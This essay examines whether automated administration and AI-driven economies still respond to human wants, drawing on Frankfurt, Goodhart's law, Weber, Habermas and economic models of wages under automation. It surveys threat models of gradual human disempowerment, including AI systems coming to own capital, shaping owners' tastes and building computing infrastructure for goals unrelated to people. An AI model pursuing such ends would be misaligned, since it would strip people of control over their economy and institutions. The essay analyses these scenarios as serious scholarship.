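# Whether AI-run economies and administrations leave room for human desire and purpose in collective decisions

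## The claim and the ways people's wants enter collective decisions

A collective decision is a choice that binds or affects many people, whether it is made by a market, an organisation or a public body. Companies, employers and governments now hand many of these choices to software that maximises or minimises a measured quantity, such as profit, cost or forecast error. Critics argue that such systems treat people as interchangeable parts, so that what people want no longer affects what happens to them. Defenders answer that people's wants still influence the result through prices, votes, surveys and public discussion. Sociologists were already arguing about bureaucracy in much the same terms before the First World War.

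Suppose a city council lets software draw its bus routes. The program takes records of where and when passengers get on and off, simulates thousands of possible networks, and selects the one with the lowest average travel time. People's wants can enter this process in several ways. The councillors presumably wanted shorter journeys, or at least a figure to show voters. Passengers supplied the records, but nobody asked them what they thought of the service, and the records leave out trips people would have made if there had been a bus. Drivers could refuse to drive the routes. A resident who loses her stop can complain to the council, which may not be able to tell her why she lost it.

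### Desires, preferences and purposes

A desire is something a person wants, whether or not she has put it into words or ranked it. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person can state or show by a choice, and which others can try to infer from data. A purpose is an end that a person or group adopts and can give reasons for. A bus passenger may desire a seat, prefer the number 14 to the number 9, and share with her neighbours the purpose of keeping their outlying estate part of the town. Ticket data give some evidence of her preference for the number 14 but none of the purpose she shares with her neighbours.

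People also have wants about their own wants. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 paper that this ability distinguishes persons from other creatures. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie and wishing that he did not. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out Frankfurt's terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act is her will. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when she also wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, so that he can understand them, but does not want to take it.

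Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, and does not care which of his desires wins. Both take the drug, so their purchase records would look the same. Any system that learns from behaviour faces this difficulty, because behaviour shows which desire won but not whether the person wanted it to win.

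Second-order wants may not always deserve more weight. The notes from Pomona College raise the possibility that someone would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on the wish to be rid of it. This might be true of a person brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure. The notes also raise the question of why the analysis should stop at the second order and not the third or fourth. Frankfurt later revised his account. As Scanlon reads his later articles, having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order wants and not with others. So what people want is not a single quantity that a system can measure, and whoever designs a system to serve people's wants has to decide which ones to serve.

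### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective function is the quantity that designers build a system to make as large or as small as possible. For the bus program it is the average

T(r) = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n,

where r is a network of routes, n is the number of trips people make on that network, and tᵢ is the length of trip i in minutes. Nobody on the council wanted a low T for its own sake. They wanted people to get around easily, and T is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they actually wanted.

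Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. In an invented example, the city has 1,000 bus trips a day: 900 along the main corridor, at 20 minutes each, and 100 from the outlying estate, at 60 minutes each. The average is 24 minutes, and the program compares two ways to lower it. An extra bus for the estate would cut its trips to 45 minutes and bring the average down to 22.5. Withdrawing the estate's route would remove its 100 trips from the records and bring the average down to 20, so the program selects withdrawal. The average falls by four minutes, but nobody travels any faster, and 100 trips a day no longer happen.

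The problem is that n depends on r, so a network can lower its average by losing passengers. T may have been a fair guide while human planners drew the routes for other reasons, since it fell in years when buses ran faster. It failed when the program began to search for any way to lower it. An engineer can fix this particular fault by counting each lost trip as if it had taken x minutes. Withdrawing the service then scores better than adding the extra bus only if x is below 45. But ticket records don't contain x. Someone has to judge how bad it is for a person to be stranded, and that is a judgement about what the buses are for.

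No one in this story meant the estate any harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about far larger dangers, arguing that poorly specified objectives and unsafe institutional incentives can produce dangerous behaviour even if the machine has no malice.

### Four points of entry

People's wants can enter a decision when someone chooses the goal, when people supply information about what they want, when people carry out the decision or refuse to, and when those affected contest the result.

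Choosing the goal matters most in the bus case, because T and x determine what happens to the estate before the program runs. This choice is also easy to overlook, since a value such as x may be in a settings file that no councillor has opened. An undated opinion article from the broadcaster TRT World argues that public officials now need to learn to "translate public values into technical parameters". If officials leave that work to a contractor, city policy will follow the contractor's guess about what the public values.

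Information about people's wants reaches decision-makers through votes, purchases, surveys, complaints and records of daily activity. Automation could well increase the amount of information they receive. Earlier administrative systems applied uniform rules to broad classes of cases, whereas machine learning, as TRT World notes, can continuously adjust decisions to a neighbourhood or a single person. The extra data still come mostly from choices among existing options, so bus ridership data cannot show that the estate's residents want a night bus when none runs.

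Carrying out a decision used to require people, who could make exceptions or refuse. A bus driver might wait for a passenger who is running for the stop, or all the drivers might strike over a timetable. In his chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster explains that whatever an institution is for, its staff must have some motive to act as it requires, either a sense of duty or fear for their careers. Driverless buses need no such motive. How much a refusal matters depends on substitutability, meaning how easily one input can replace another, such as a worker, without changing the measured result.

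People have long been able to contest administrative decisions. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, included among the defining traits of a modern office a regulated procedure for the governed to appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. An appeal needs an identifiable decision and reasons that someone can examine. TRT World points to two ways learning systems make this harder. A citizen may ask why her case went differently from her neighbour's when no human decided either of them. If the system changes from week to week, a court also has to work out which version it is reviewing.

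### Weber and Habermas

The claim that efficient systems leave no room for what people want also traces mainly to Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote that list. He described modern institutions as "rational", but he used the word in several senses. Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, distinguishes practical, theoretical, formal and substantive rationality in Weber's work. The argument about optimising systems mostly concerns the last two.

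On Elster's account of Weber, an economy, a legal system or an administration is formally rational to the extent that people can calculate and predict what it will do. Capital accounting is the highest form of this in economic life. In law it means that a court considers only the clear, general features of a case. A bus timetable that follows a published formula is formally rational, whatever its effect on the estate. An institution is substantively rational when it systematically aims at a particular outcome, such as a certain distribution of income or life-chances. A bus network meets this description if the council designs it so that every district can reach the hospital.

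Weber thought the two could diverge, and that the difference fell along class lines. He wrote that formal equality before the law and calculable administration suited bourgeois interests and did not serve people without property. Elster adds that even if formal rationality benefits the economically powerful, it does not follow that they set it up for that purpose, and he denies that anyone consciously chose it as a means. If he is right, an automated system could favour the rich without anyone having designed it to, so critics who allege intent need evidence beyond the system's effects, and defenders cannot prove it fair just by showing that nobody intended the bias.

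Weber describes the official less gloomily than his reputation suggests. In the fuller translation of the same chapter that *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, he contrasts the vassal, who was loyal to a person, with the modern official, who is loyal to "impersonal and functional purposes". The office must regulate matters by general rules instead of case-by-case commands. Such rules protect people as well as constrain them, since residents of an estate who have no friends at the town hall are better off under a rule than under a system of favours. But in the debate excerpted as *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization*, Weber (1909) told a conference in Vienna that he dreaded a world of "nothing but small cogs". He added that the development could not be changed and that they could only ask about its consequences.

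Weber's account only partly fits software. TRT World presents algorithmic government as a continuation of that account, with a tighter "iron cage", but its article also supplies the reason the fit is partial. Weber's officials keep written files and apply fairly stable rules that a person can learn. A model that learns from data uses statistical correlations that its operators may be unable to explain, and it can treat neighbours differently. Citizens can predict its decisions less well than those of the old office, so by Weber's own criterion of calculability it may be less formally rational.

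Kalberg stresses that for Weber, rationalisation could advance at different paces in law, the economy, politics and religion. Rome had a highly rationalised law long before industry existed, and England, the first country to industrialise, did not adopt Roman law. A finding that people's wants have dropped out of bus planning is therefore little evidence about courts or elections, and each kind of decision has to be studied separately.

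According to Scambler's *A Brief Intro to Habermas' Critical Theory*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas agreed with Weber that "iron cage" rationalisation had happened but denied that it was inevitable or irreversible. His account rests on a division between lifeworld and system. The lifeworld is the everyday world in which people coordinate by talking, giving reasons and reaching a shared understanding. The system consists of the economy and the state administration, where money and power coordinate what people do without anyone having to convince anyone else.

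In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Habermas argues that money and power can sometimes replace talk in the material work of keeping a society supplied without doing harm. Harm follows when they take over functions that the lifeworld cannot give up: passing on a culture, holding a community together and bringing up its members. He calls this colonisation, and he regarded its extent as a matter for empirical research that could not be deduced from a definition.

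On this view, a city could let software run its buses and lose nothing important, so long as the buses were only a means of moving people around. The estate's route is a harder case, because if residents see the bus as what keeps them part of the town, withdrawing it is partly a decision about community, and Habermas would want people to make it by discussion. His criterion does not settle whether the bus is only transport or also a tie to the town, and the two sides of an actual dispute would probably disagree about that.

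Habermas also warned against studying such changes from one side only. He argued that theorists who describe society purely as a set of systems, from the outside, reduce damage to people's way of life to a mere disequilibrium, and that those who describe only how change feels to the people living through it miss the workings of the economy and the state. An average travel time is an outsider's measure in this sense, as are most of the figures that optimising software uses.

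### Three strengths of the claim and two tests

Critics of automated decisions make claims of quite different strength, often together. The strongest is that people's wants play no role at all. This is hard to defend as a general claim, since a single decision that follows what people want refutes it, and even the bus program began with councillors who wanted shorter journeys. It is more plausible when the people who set a goal are no longer in charge, for example if the councillors retire and the program goes on minimising T although their successors never look at it. Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns come close to the strongest claim when they argue that government by data correlation bypasses people's capacity to reflect.

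A weaker version of the claim holds that people's wants play a smaller role than they used to. The fair comparison is with the planner or committee that the software replaced, who may have ignored the estate for decades. The thesis of gradual disempowerment is a claim of this kind about whole societies. It holds that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and cooperation.

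The wants of a few people may also replace those of the many. Human wants may then matter as much as ever to the outcome, but they are the wants of owners, large customers or senior officials. Weber's remark about people without property suggests this possibility. The difference matters in practice, because a city needs one remedy if a single developer controls its software and another if nobody does.

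Two tests help tell these versions apart. One is responsiveness, or how much a decision would change if what people want changed. If more of the estate's residents begin travelling to the hospital by bus, boardings rise and the program may move buses towards them. But if the same residents come to want a service after ten at night, the routes stay the same because the records don't capture that wish. The direction of the response also matters. A program that raised fares whenever patients needed the hospital bus more would be responding to their wants, but at their expense. Repeating the test for different groups shows whose wants affect the decision.

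The other test is whether people set the goal themselves, directly or through representatives they can remove, and can still change it. A decision can pass this test and fail the test of responsiveness. If the town votes in a referendum for the lowest average travel time and the estate then loses its bus, the town chose the goal, but what the estate's residents wanted had no effect on the route.

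Conversely, a system can respond closely to people's desires and still give them no say over its purpose. Suppose software in a care home sets the meals, heating and daily timetable using sensors and what residents leave on their plates. The rooms are warm, the food suits the residents, and the menu changes within days when their tastes do. But the residents did not choose the software's goals and cannot change them. One day, several of them propose to cook Sunday lunch themselves, knowing that it will be worse. The system gives them no way to get this proposal adopted, because it measures how well they eat, and what they want is to do the cooking.

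In the home's defense, most residents might prefer the better lunch, and people can hand decisions to others without losing anything they value if they can take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction. Under their definition, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while remaining materially prosperous, but delegation alone is not such a loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Albania's government has given its digital assistant Diella a formal role in public procurement, and TRT World reports that it remains a supervised workflow tool. If its supervisors can and do overrule it, Albanians have delegated a task but kept authority over it.

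## How markets respond to wants when people earn less from work

### From a want to a price

In a market, people influence what gets supplied by paying for what they want. Suppose ten residents of an outlying estate work late shifts and want a ride home after the last bus, and a minibus operator can provide one for £40 a night. If each of the ten will pay £5, the operator takes £50 and has a reason to run the service. If more people want seats than the minibus has, he can raise the fare, and the profit may attract a second operator. The two operators' demand for drivers and vehicles then raises the cost of hiring them, so a wedding party across the city that has never heard of the shift workers hires one coach instead of two.

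Then the ten residents lose hours at work, and each can spare only £3. The operator would now collect £30 for a service that costs him £40, so he stops running it, although the residents want to get home as much as they did before. A single gambler who will pay £45 for a car to the casino now outbids all ten shift workers combined. Economists use the term "effective demand" for wants that people are able and willing to pay for. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a very poor man may wish for a coach and six horses, but nobody will ever bring one to market to satisfy him.

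Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, made the best-known case for prices in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and firms all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek thought no planner could do as well, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, including knowledge of how much their own ends matter to them. One passenger on the minibus may be going home to sleep and another to nurse her father. The operator doesn't have to ask why they are travelling, and the passengers don't have to agree on which purpose is worthier. On this argument, the impersonality that critics since Weber have complained of lets strangers serve one another without first agreeing on a common purpose.

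Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge assumes that the people who have the knowledge also have money to spend. The price of electricity rises just as readily when a data centre buys more as when households do. Prices also do little for purposes that people can only pursue together. The estate's residents may want to keep the estate part of the town, but each fare pays only for one seat on one night.

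### What ties production to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) accept that today's economy mostly produces what people want. They attribute this to consumer spending and pay for labour. By their figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, in the United States, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

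The two percentages describe the same output, since every dollar of output is both somebody's purchase and somebody's income. Firms need workers and pay them, and the workers spend their pay on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. If AI systems did the work instead, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and firms would depend less on people both as staff and as customers. However, a fall in wages would not reduce consumer spending one for one, because pensioners, benefit claimants and shareholders also buy things.

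People also steer the economy deliberately through boycotts, strikes, donations and refusing to work for certain industries. Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour would weaken these too, because an industry could use machines in place of people who refuse to work for it. But they put more weight on ordinary purchases, which guide most production without anyone intending it.

Firms will probably replace workers with AI even if nobody wants the overall result. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. Training a person takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing it runs on. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers and mostly not to software. And if people think a trade will disappear, fewer of them learn it, which gives employers more reason to automate it.

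Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through shares or a universal income, but have less influence over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy, for instance because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

### An economy of a hundred people

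A small invented economy helps illustrate the difference between losing wages and losing influence. It has 100 people and an output of 100. Labour income is 60, split equally so that each person earns 0.6, and capital income is 40, all of which goes to ten owners. If people spend everything they receive, the 90 who own no capital spend 54, so they direct 54% of what the economy produces.

Output then doubles to 200 while labour income falls to 10. The 90 now earn 9 between them, so they direct 4.5% of spending and can buy only a sixth of what they used to. If labour income had stayed at 60, they would still have bought 54 units' worth. Their share of spending would have fallen only to 27%, reducing their relative influence without making them poorer.

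If all 100 people owned equal amounts of capital, the 90 would direct 90% of spending both before and after the change. In another case, firms keep 150 of the capital income and spend it on computing equipment, so households receive only 50.

| Case | Output | Household spending | Spending by the 90 | Their share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, ten owners | 100 | 100 | 54 | 54% |
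| After automation, ten owners | 200 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
| After automation, equal ownership | 200 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Ten owners, firms reinvest 150 | 200 | 50 | 9 | 4.5% |
| Equal ownership, firms reinvest 150 | 200 | 50 | 45 | 22.5% |

In the last two cases, households direct only 25% of spending, even when they all own the same amount of capital. How far wants still guide production therefore depends on whether labour income falls, who owns the capital, and whether the owners can access what it earns.

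### Whether wages fall

How far labour income falls depends on how easily machines can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. A common way to put this into a model is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

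Y = A [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and a is the weight on capital. When σ is below 1, the two inputs need each other. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, uses the example of hammers and hands: a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so piling up hammers makes hands more valuable and raises labour's share of income. When σ is above 1, piling up capital raises capital's share instead. As σ grows without limit, a machine becomes a complete replacement for a worker.

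Historical evidence suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is low. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily replace labour in the American economy. He also notes that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. But all of these estimates come from economies where machines could not do many of the jobs, and he expects σ to rise above 1 once robots and computers can do all work.

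Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages can collapse even if σ stays low. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means for them AI able to perform every task that people can. They divide work into very small tasks of differing complexity, and their σ describes how well one task can make up for another. People can do all the tasks, machines can do a fraction Φ of them, and Φ grows as computing advances. As long as capital is plentiful relative to the tasks machines can do, people do only the remaining tasks, and output is

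Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Automation changes the weights in this function but not σ. If K, L and A all equal 1 and σ is 0.5, output is 1/(Φ² + (1−Φ)²) and the wage is Y²(1−Φ)². The wage rises from 1 with no automation to about 1.46 when machines can do 29% of tasks, because cheap machine work makes the human part of production more valuable. It then falls as workers crowd into fewer tasks, returning to 1 at 50%. Beyond that point, a worker and a unit of capital are interchangeable at the margin, so both earn A and output is A(K + L).

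The turning point depends on how much capital there is per worker. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the two become interchangeable only when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, about 91%. Wages also fall much more steeply in this case. Korinek and Suh plot an example with this much capital and a σ of 0.2, in which wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by some 85%.

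Employment figures would not reveal the wage collapse, because everyone in the model has work throughout, at whatever wage the market will bear. Rising wages are little reassurance either, since wages also rise before they collapse. In the example with equal capital and labour, labour's share of income is an earlier warning sign, as it has already dropped from 100% to 85% by the time wages peak. A finding that AI has displaced few workers so far is therefore evidence against rapid change now, but it is little evidence about what will happen when machines can do most of the remaining work.

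Capital doesn't stand still while this goes on. Automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital raises wages again, so the outcome depends on which moves faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
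- In the aggressive scenario, the same happens within five years, and the collapse comes after about three.
- In the fourth, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Investment catches up around year nine and wages recover.

The model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5, after full automation. Whether this happens depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The argument for a limit is that a brain has finite computing power. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the baseline AGI scenario, and that in the business-as-usual case people keep their share of income, at least initially. Anyone who treats the chart as a forecast is therefore assuming that the limit exists.

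People may also decline to automate some work even when they could. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as those of priests and judges "nostalgic", and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. The desire for a human to hear one's case supports wages directly, because people will pay for it. Scarcity of raw materials has the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals to their model, with a 10% weight in production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case.

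Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages and a harsher one about labour's share. He asks how much computing capacity, or compute, it would take to replace a person's work. Eventually machines do all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that the economy can't keep growing without, such as producing energy. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

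Y = c (Q + H),

where Q is the machines' total compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all human work, and c is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker then earns the value of the compute she saves. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

The result concerns the very long run. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If a brain's capacity is a fair guide to the computing needed to replace a person, replacing eight billion people would take at least 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Machine capacity would have to grow some 80,000-fold before labour's share fell to half.

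Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn at least what they earned before. If wages outside the zone were lower than that, moving people into it would raise total output. In a competitive economy no such gain goes unused, so wages outside can't be lower.

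Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after the collapse is 0.5, the same as people would earn if machines could do nothing. A worker whose pay has fallen from 1.4 to 0.5 is much worse off than she was, though no worse off than she would be in a world without machines.

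As Restrepo acknowledges, his argument also fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land or energy, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents combined would still rise, which helps those who own land. Kulveit is more pessimistic in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. He objects to economists' frequent claim that comparative advantage, the gain from each party doing what it gives up least to do, will keep human labour worth hiring. An AI system need not give up one job to do another, he argues, because its operator can start a second copy. If copies are cheap enough, the theory is consistent with human labour worth a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, too little for anyone to bother hiring. In Restrepo's model this could not happen to workers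 as a group, since compute that replaced people so cheaply would make goods just as cheaply. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether inputs such as land and energy stay scarce, and about the trouble of employing slow humans among fast machines.

### Living on capital

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, argues that humans would still receive income if wages collapsed. This is his main objection to the economic part of the gradual disempowerment thesis. People own the capital now and will keep owning it by default, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more of them. AI advisers could invest for the owners. Davidson grants that most people could lose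 out badly, but he expects economic power to concentrate among a few humans instead of humans losing it altogether.

In the hundred-person economy with ten owners, human wants still direct all the spending, but 95.5% of it comes from those ten people. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that human wants stop mattering, but a poor one to the claim that most people's wants stop mattering.

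It also depends on AI systems not becoming owners themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some may effectively own themselves. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward this, since an owner can let software make as much money as possible unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* criticizes economists for usually assuming, without discussion, that AI systems won't be owners. Their models treat consumption as something humans do. If AI systems had money and goals of their own, their spending would also be consumption, and firms would compete to supply it. The models also take property rights as given, although ownership is often an entry in a database run by the state or a company, and it lasts only as long as someone with power enforces it. If a cleverer system could reshape owners' tastes, they might also end up buying what suits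 the system.

Kulveit illustrates the danger of such assumptions with an example. If an analysis makes ten of them, each with a 60% chance of being right and each able to overturn the result, it holds in only 0.6% of cases. That figure is correct only if the ten are independent, which they probably aren't, since a state strong enough to enforce property rights could also forbid AI systems to own anything. Still, Davidson's reply depends on the listed assumptions being true.

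*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares people living on capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy owned almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents, but industry still overtook it. The comparison is suggestive, though aristocrats who sold land and bought railway shares in time could profit from industry without understanding engines. The aristocracy also lost its position to other humans, whereas the paper is about humans losing theirs to AI.

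Trammell, whose essay is one of Kulveit's targets, doubts that ownership could be spread widely enough to avoid the ten-owner case, for reasons that don't depend on AI having goals of its own. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares at all. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house doesn't help produce robots or chips. A growing part of the gains also comes from private companies, which most people can't invest in. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

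Equal ownership of capital would not last either. Suppose two people each own half of the capital and it earns 20% a year. One reinvests all her returns and the other spends half of hers. After 20 years the first owns about 85% of the total. In the past, accumulating capital partly corrected such gaps by lowering returns and raising wages, but Trammell argues that this correction disappears once capital can replace labour. Over long periods, nearly everything then goes to those who started out richest, saved most and were most willing to take well-judged risks.

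### Taxing the returns

Governments could redistribute the income. Davidson suggests taxing AI systems' earnings, if they have any, at more than 50%, and Restrepo mentions a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land. In the hundred-person economy with ten owners, a 26% tax on capital income, shared equally among everyone, would let the other 90 people spend 54 again. Restoring their 54% share of spending would take a tax of about 58%. These rates are high for income taxes, but not unprecedented.

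Taxes on capital would be difficult to collect. Trammell argues that full automation would make capital even more mobile than it is now, because an owner could build a robot factory anywhere without needing skilled workers nearby. She wouldn't have to move any equipment either. Suppose she has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax rate, so she puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted enough capital this way might outgrow all the others combined and have no reason to fear their sanctions. Trammell concludes that a tax able to contain inequality would need international agreement. A tax on land and minerals would avoid the problem, since nobody can move them abroad, but their owners receive only around 5%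 of world income.

A tax on returns also restores less of the 90's influence than equal ownership would. They could buy what they wanted, but the ten would still decide what the firms build next. Trammell therefore prefers to redistribute capital itself, for example by taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. Redistributing capital would also leave people less dependent on a government's continued willingness to pay them.

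### Investment as deferred consumption

In the last two rows of the table, households direct only a quarter of spending, which looks alarming even if ownership is equal. One answer is that investment is postponed consumption. Trammell writes, in a comparison of taxes on capital and consumption, that "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed". If so, the 150 that firms spend on computing equipment serves shareholders who want to wait and consume more later.

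Korinek and Suh's model partly supports this. It has no AI consumers, and a representative household decides how much to save only by weighing present against future consumption. At the starting values, replacing worn-out capital takes about 22% of output. After full automation, the same formulas imply that the household reinvests 56% of output indefinitely because returns are so high. Consumption falls to 44% of output even though people make every decision. A shrinking consumer share of GDP therefore does not by itself show that people have lost control of the economy.

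But the model assumes that the household can stop saving whenever it likes, and real owners may not be able to. Trammell expects the rich to make more use of trusts that leave wealth to their descendants without the right to spend it quickly, and of foundations that commit themselves to spending slowly. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year. One that earned 20% and paid out the minimum would still grow by about 14% a year, and most of its wealth would never fund anyone's consumption.

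Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that builds vast computing infrastructure for goals that have nothing to do with people. From outside, it could look much like an economy of patient savers, with booming investment and a small share of output going to consumers. Shareholders could tell the two apart by asking for their money. If they can vote for a dividend and the firm stops buying processors to pay it, the investment depended on their choice to put off spending. If a trust deed or an automated investment policy prevents them, they own the capital on paper, but their wants don't affect how it is used.

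## How scheduling and dispatch software treats workers as interchangeable

Optimising software also affects people who keep their jobs and their wages. A supermarket's program assigns the Saturday night shift, and a delivery app assigns each meal to a rider. Researchers call this algorithmic management, a term Min Kyung Lee and colleagues coined in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. It covers software that does some or all of a manager's tasks, such as setting shifts, timing work or scoring performance.

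### The assignment problem

Much of this software solves some version of what mathematicians call the assignment problem. Suppose a manager has n workers and n jobs, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of giving job j to worker i. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if worker i gets job j, and 0 if not. The program looks for the plan that

minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ,

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every job j and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every worker i.

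The two conditions mean that each job goes to exactly one worker and each worker gets exactly one job. The cost may be wages in a shop or, in a delivery app, the minutes rider i needs to reach restaurant j. Real rotas add conditions, such as a minimum rest between shifts.

Ten workers can be assigned to ten jobs in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty workers to twenty jobs in more than two billion billion. A manager working by hand settles for a plan that looks reasonable, and may well remember who asked for Friday off. Software can find the cheapest plan, using methods that go back to a 1955 paper by the American mathematician Harold Kuhn. It then rejects any plan that costs a few pence more, even if the staff would much prefer it.

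Each worker enters this problem only as a row of costs. If two workers have identical rows, swapping them leaves the total cost unchanged, and the program may choose between them by staff number, even if one has a father to look after in the evenings and the other is free all day.

### Ana and Ben

In a simple example, Ana and Ben split a morning shift and an evening shift between them. Ana costs the employer £10 in the morning and £11 in the evening, and Ben costs £11 in the morning and £10 in the evening. Ana wants the evening shift because she has lectures in the morning. Ben wants the morning shift so that he can put his daughter to bed. The cheapest plan costs £20 and gives each of them the shift they don't want. The plan that gives them the shifts they want costs £22.

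Now suppose the designer subtracts a reward, λ, from the total for each wish that a plan meets.

| Plan | Cost | Wishes met | Total the program minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana morning, Ben evening | £20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ana evening, Ben morning | £22 | 2 | 22 − 2λ |

The program chooses the swap if 22 − 2λ is less than 20, that is, if λ exceeds 1. λ is the most that the employer will pay to meet one wish. A program that leaves wishes out gives the same results as one with λ set to zero, so leaving them out is a design choice, even if nobody remembers making it.

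The designer could set λ by finding out what the shifts are worth to the workers. If Ana would give up £3 to work the evening and Ben £2 to work the morning, the cheapest plan saves the employer £2 and costs the two of them £5. They could pay the £2 themselves and still be better off, but the software gives them no way to propose it. A single λ also gives every wish the same weight, whether a worker has a child to collect or just dislikes getting up. The designer could give stronger wishes more weight, but then workers would have a reason to exaggerate.

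Even without λ, workers' wants can affect the plan if unhappy workers quit. Suppose each disliked shift adds one percentage point to the chance that a worker quits, and replacing her costs £200. Each disliked shift then adds an expected £2. If the program counts this, the original plan costs £24 and the swap costs £22, so it chooses the swap. If there is a queue of applicants and replacing a worker costs only £50, each disliked shift adds 50p, and the program keeps the original plan at £21. Ana and Ben want the same things in both cases, but their wants change the rota only when they are expensive to replace. Software that could do their jobs would weaken their position further.

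### Deferred acceptance

An algorithm can be just as impersonal and still start from what people want. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a method now known as deferred acceptance. It needs each person's own ranking of the options and an order of priority among the people for each option. For shifts, the employer might base priority on seniority, skill or cost. The method then works as follows:

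1. Each worker applies for the shift she ranks highest.
2. For each shift, the program provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and turns the others away.
3. Each worker without a shift applies for the next one on her list. If she has a higher priority than the person provisionally holding it, she displaces that person, who then applies elsewhere.
4. When everyone has a shift, the provisional places become final.

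Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben, and the shop adds an afternoon shift. Ana and Chloe both rank the evening first and the morning second, while Ben ranks the morning first and the afternoon second. Chloe has priority over Ana for the evening, and Ana has priority over Ben for the morning. Chloe gets the evening, so Ana applies for the morning and displaces Ben, who takes the afternoon. If Chloe came to want the afternoon most, all three would get their first choice.

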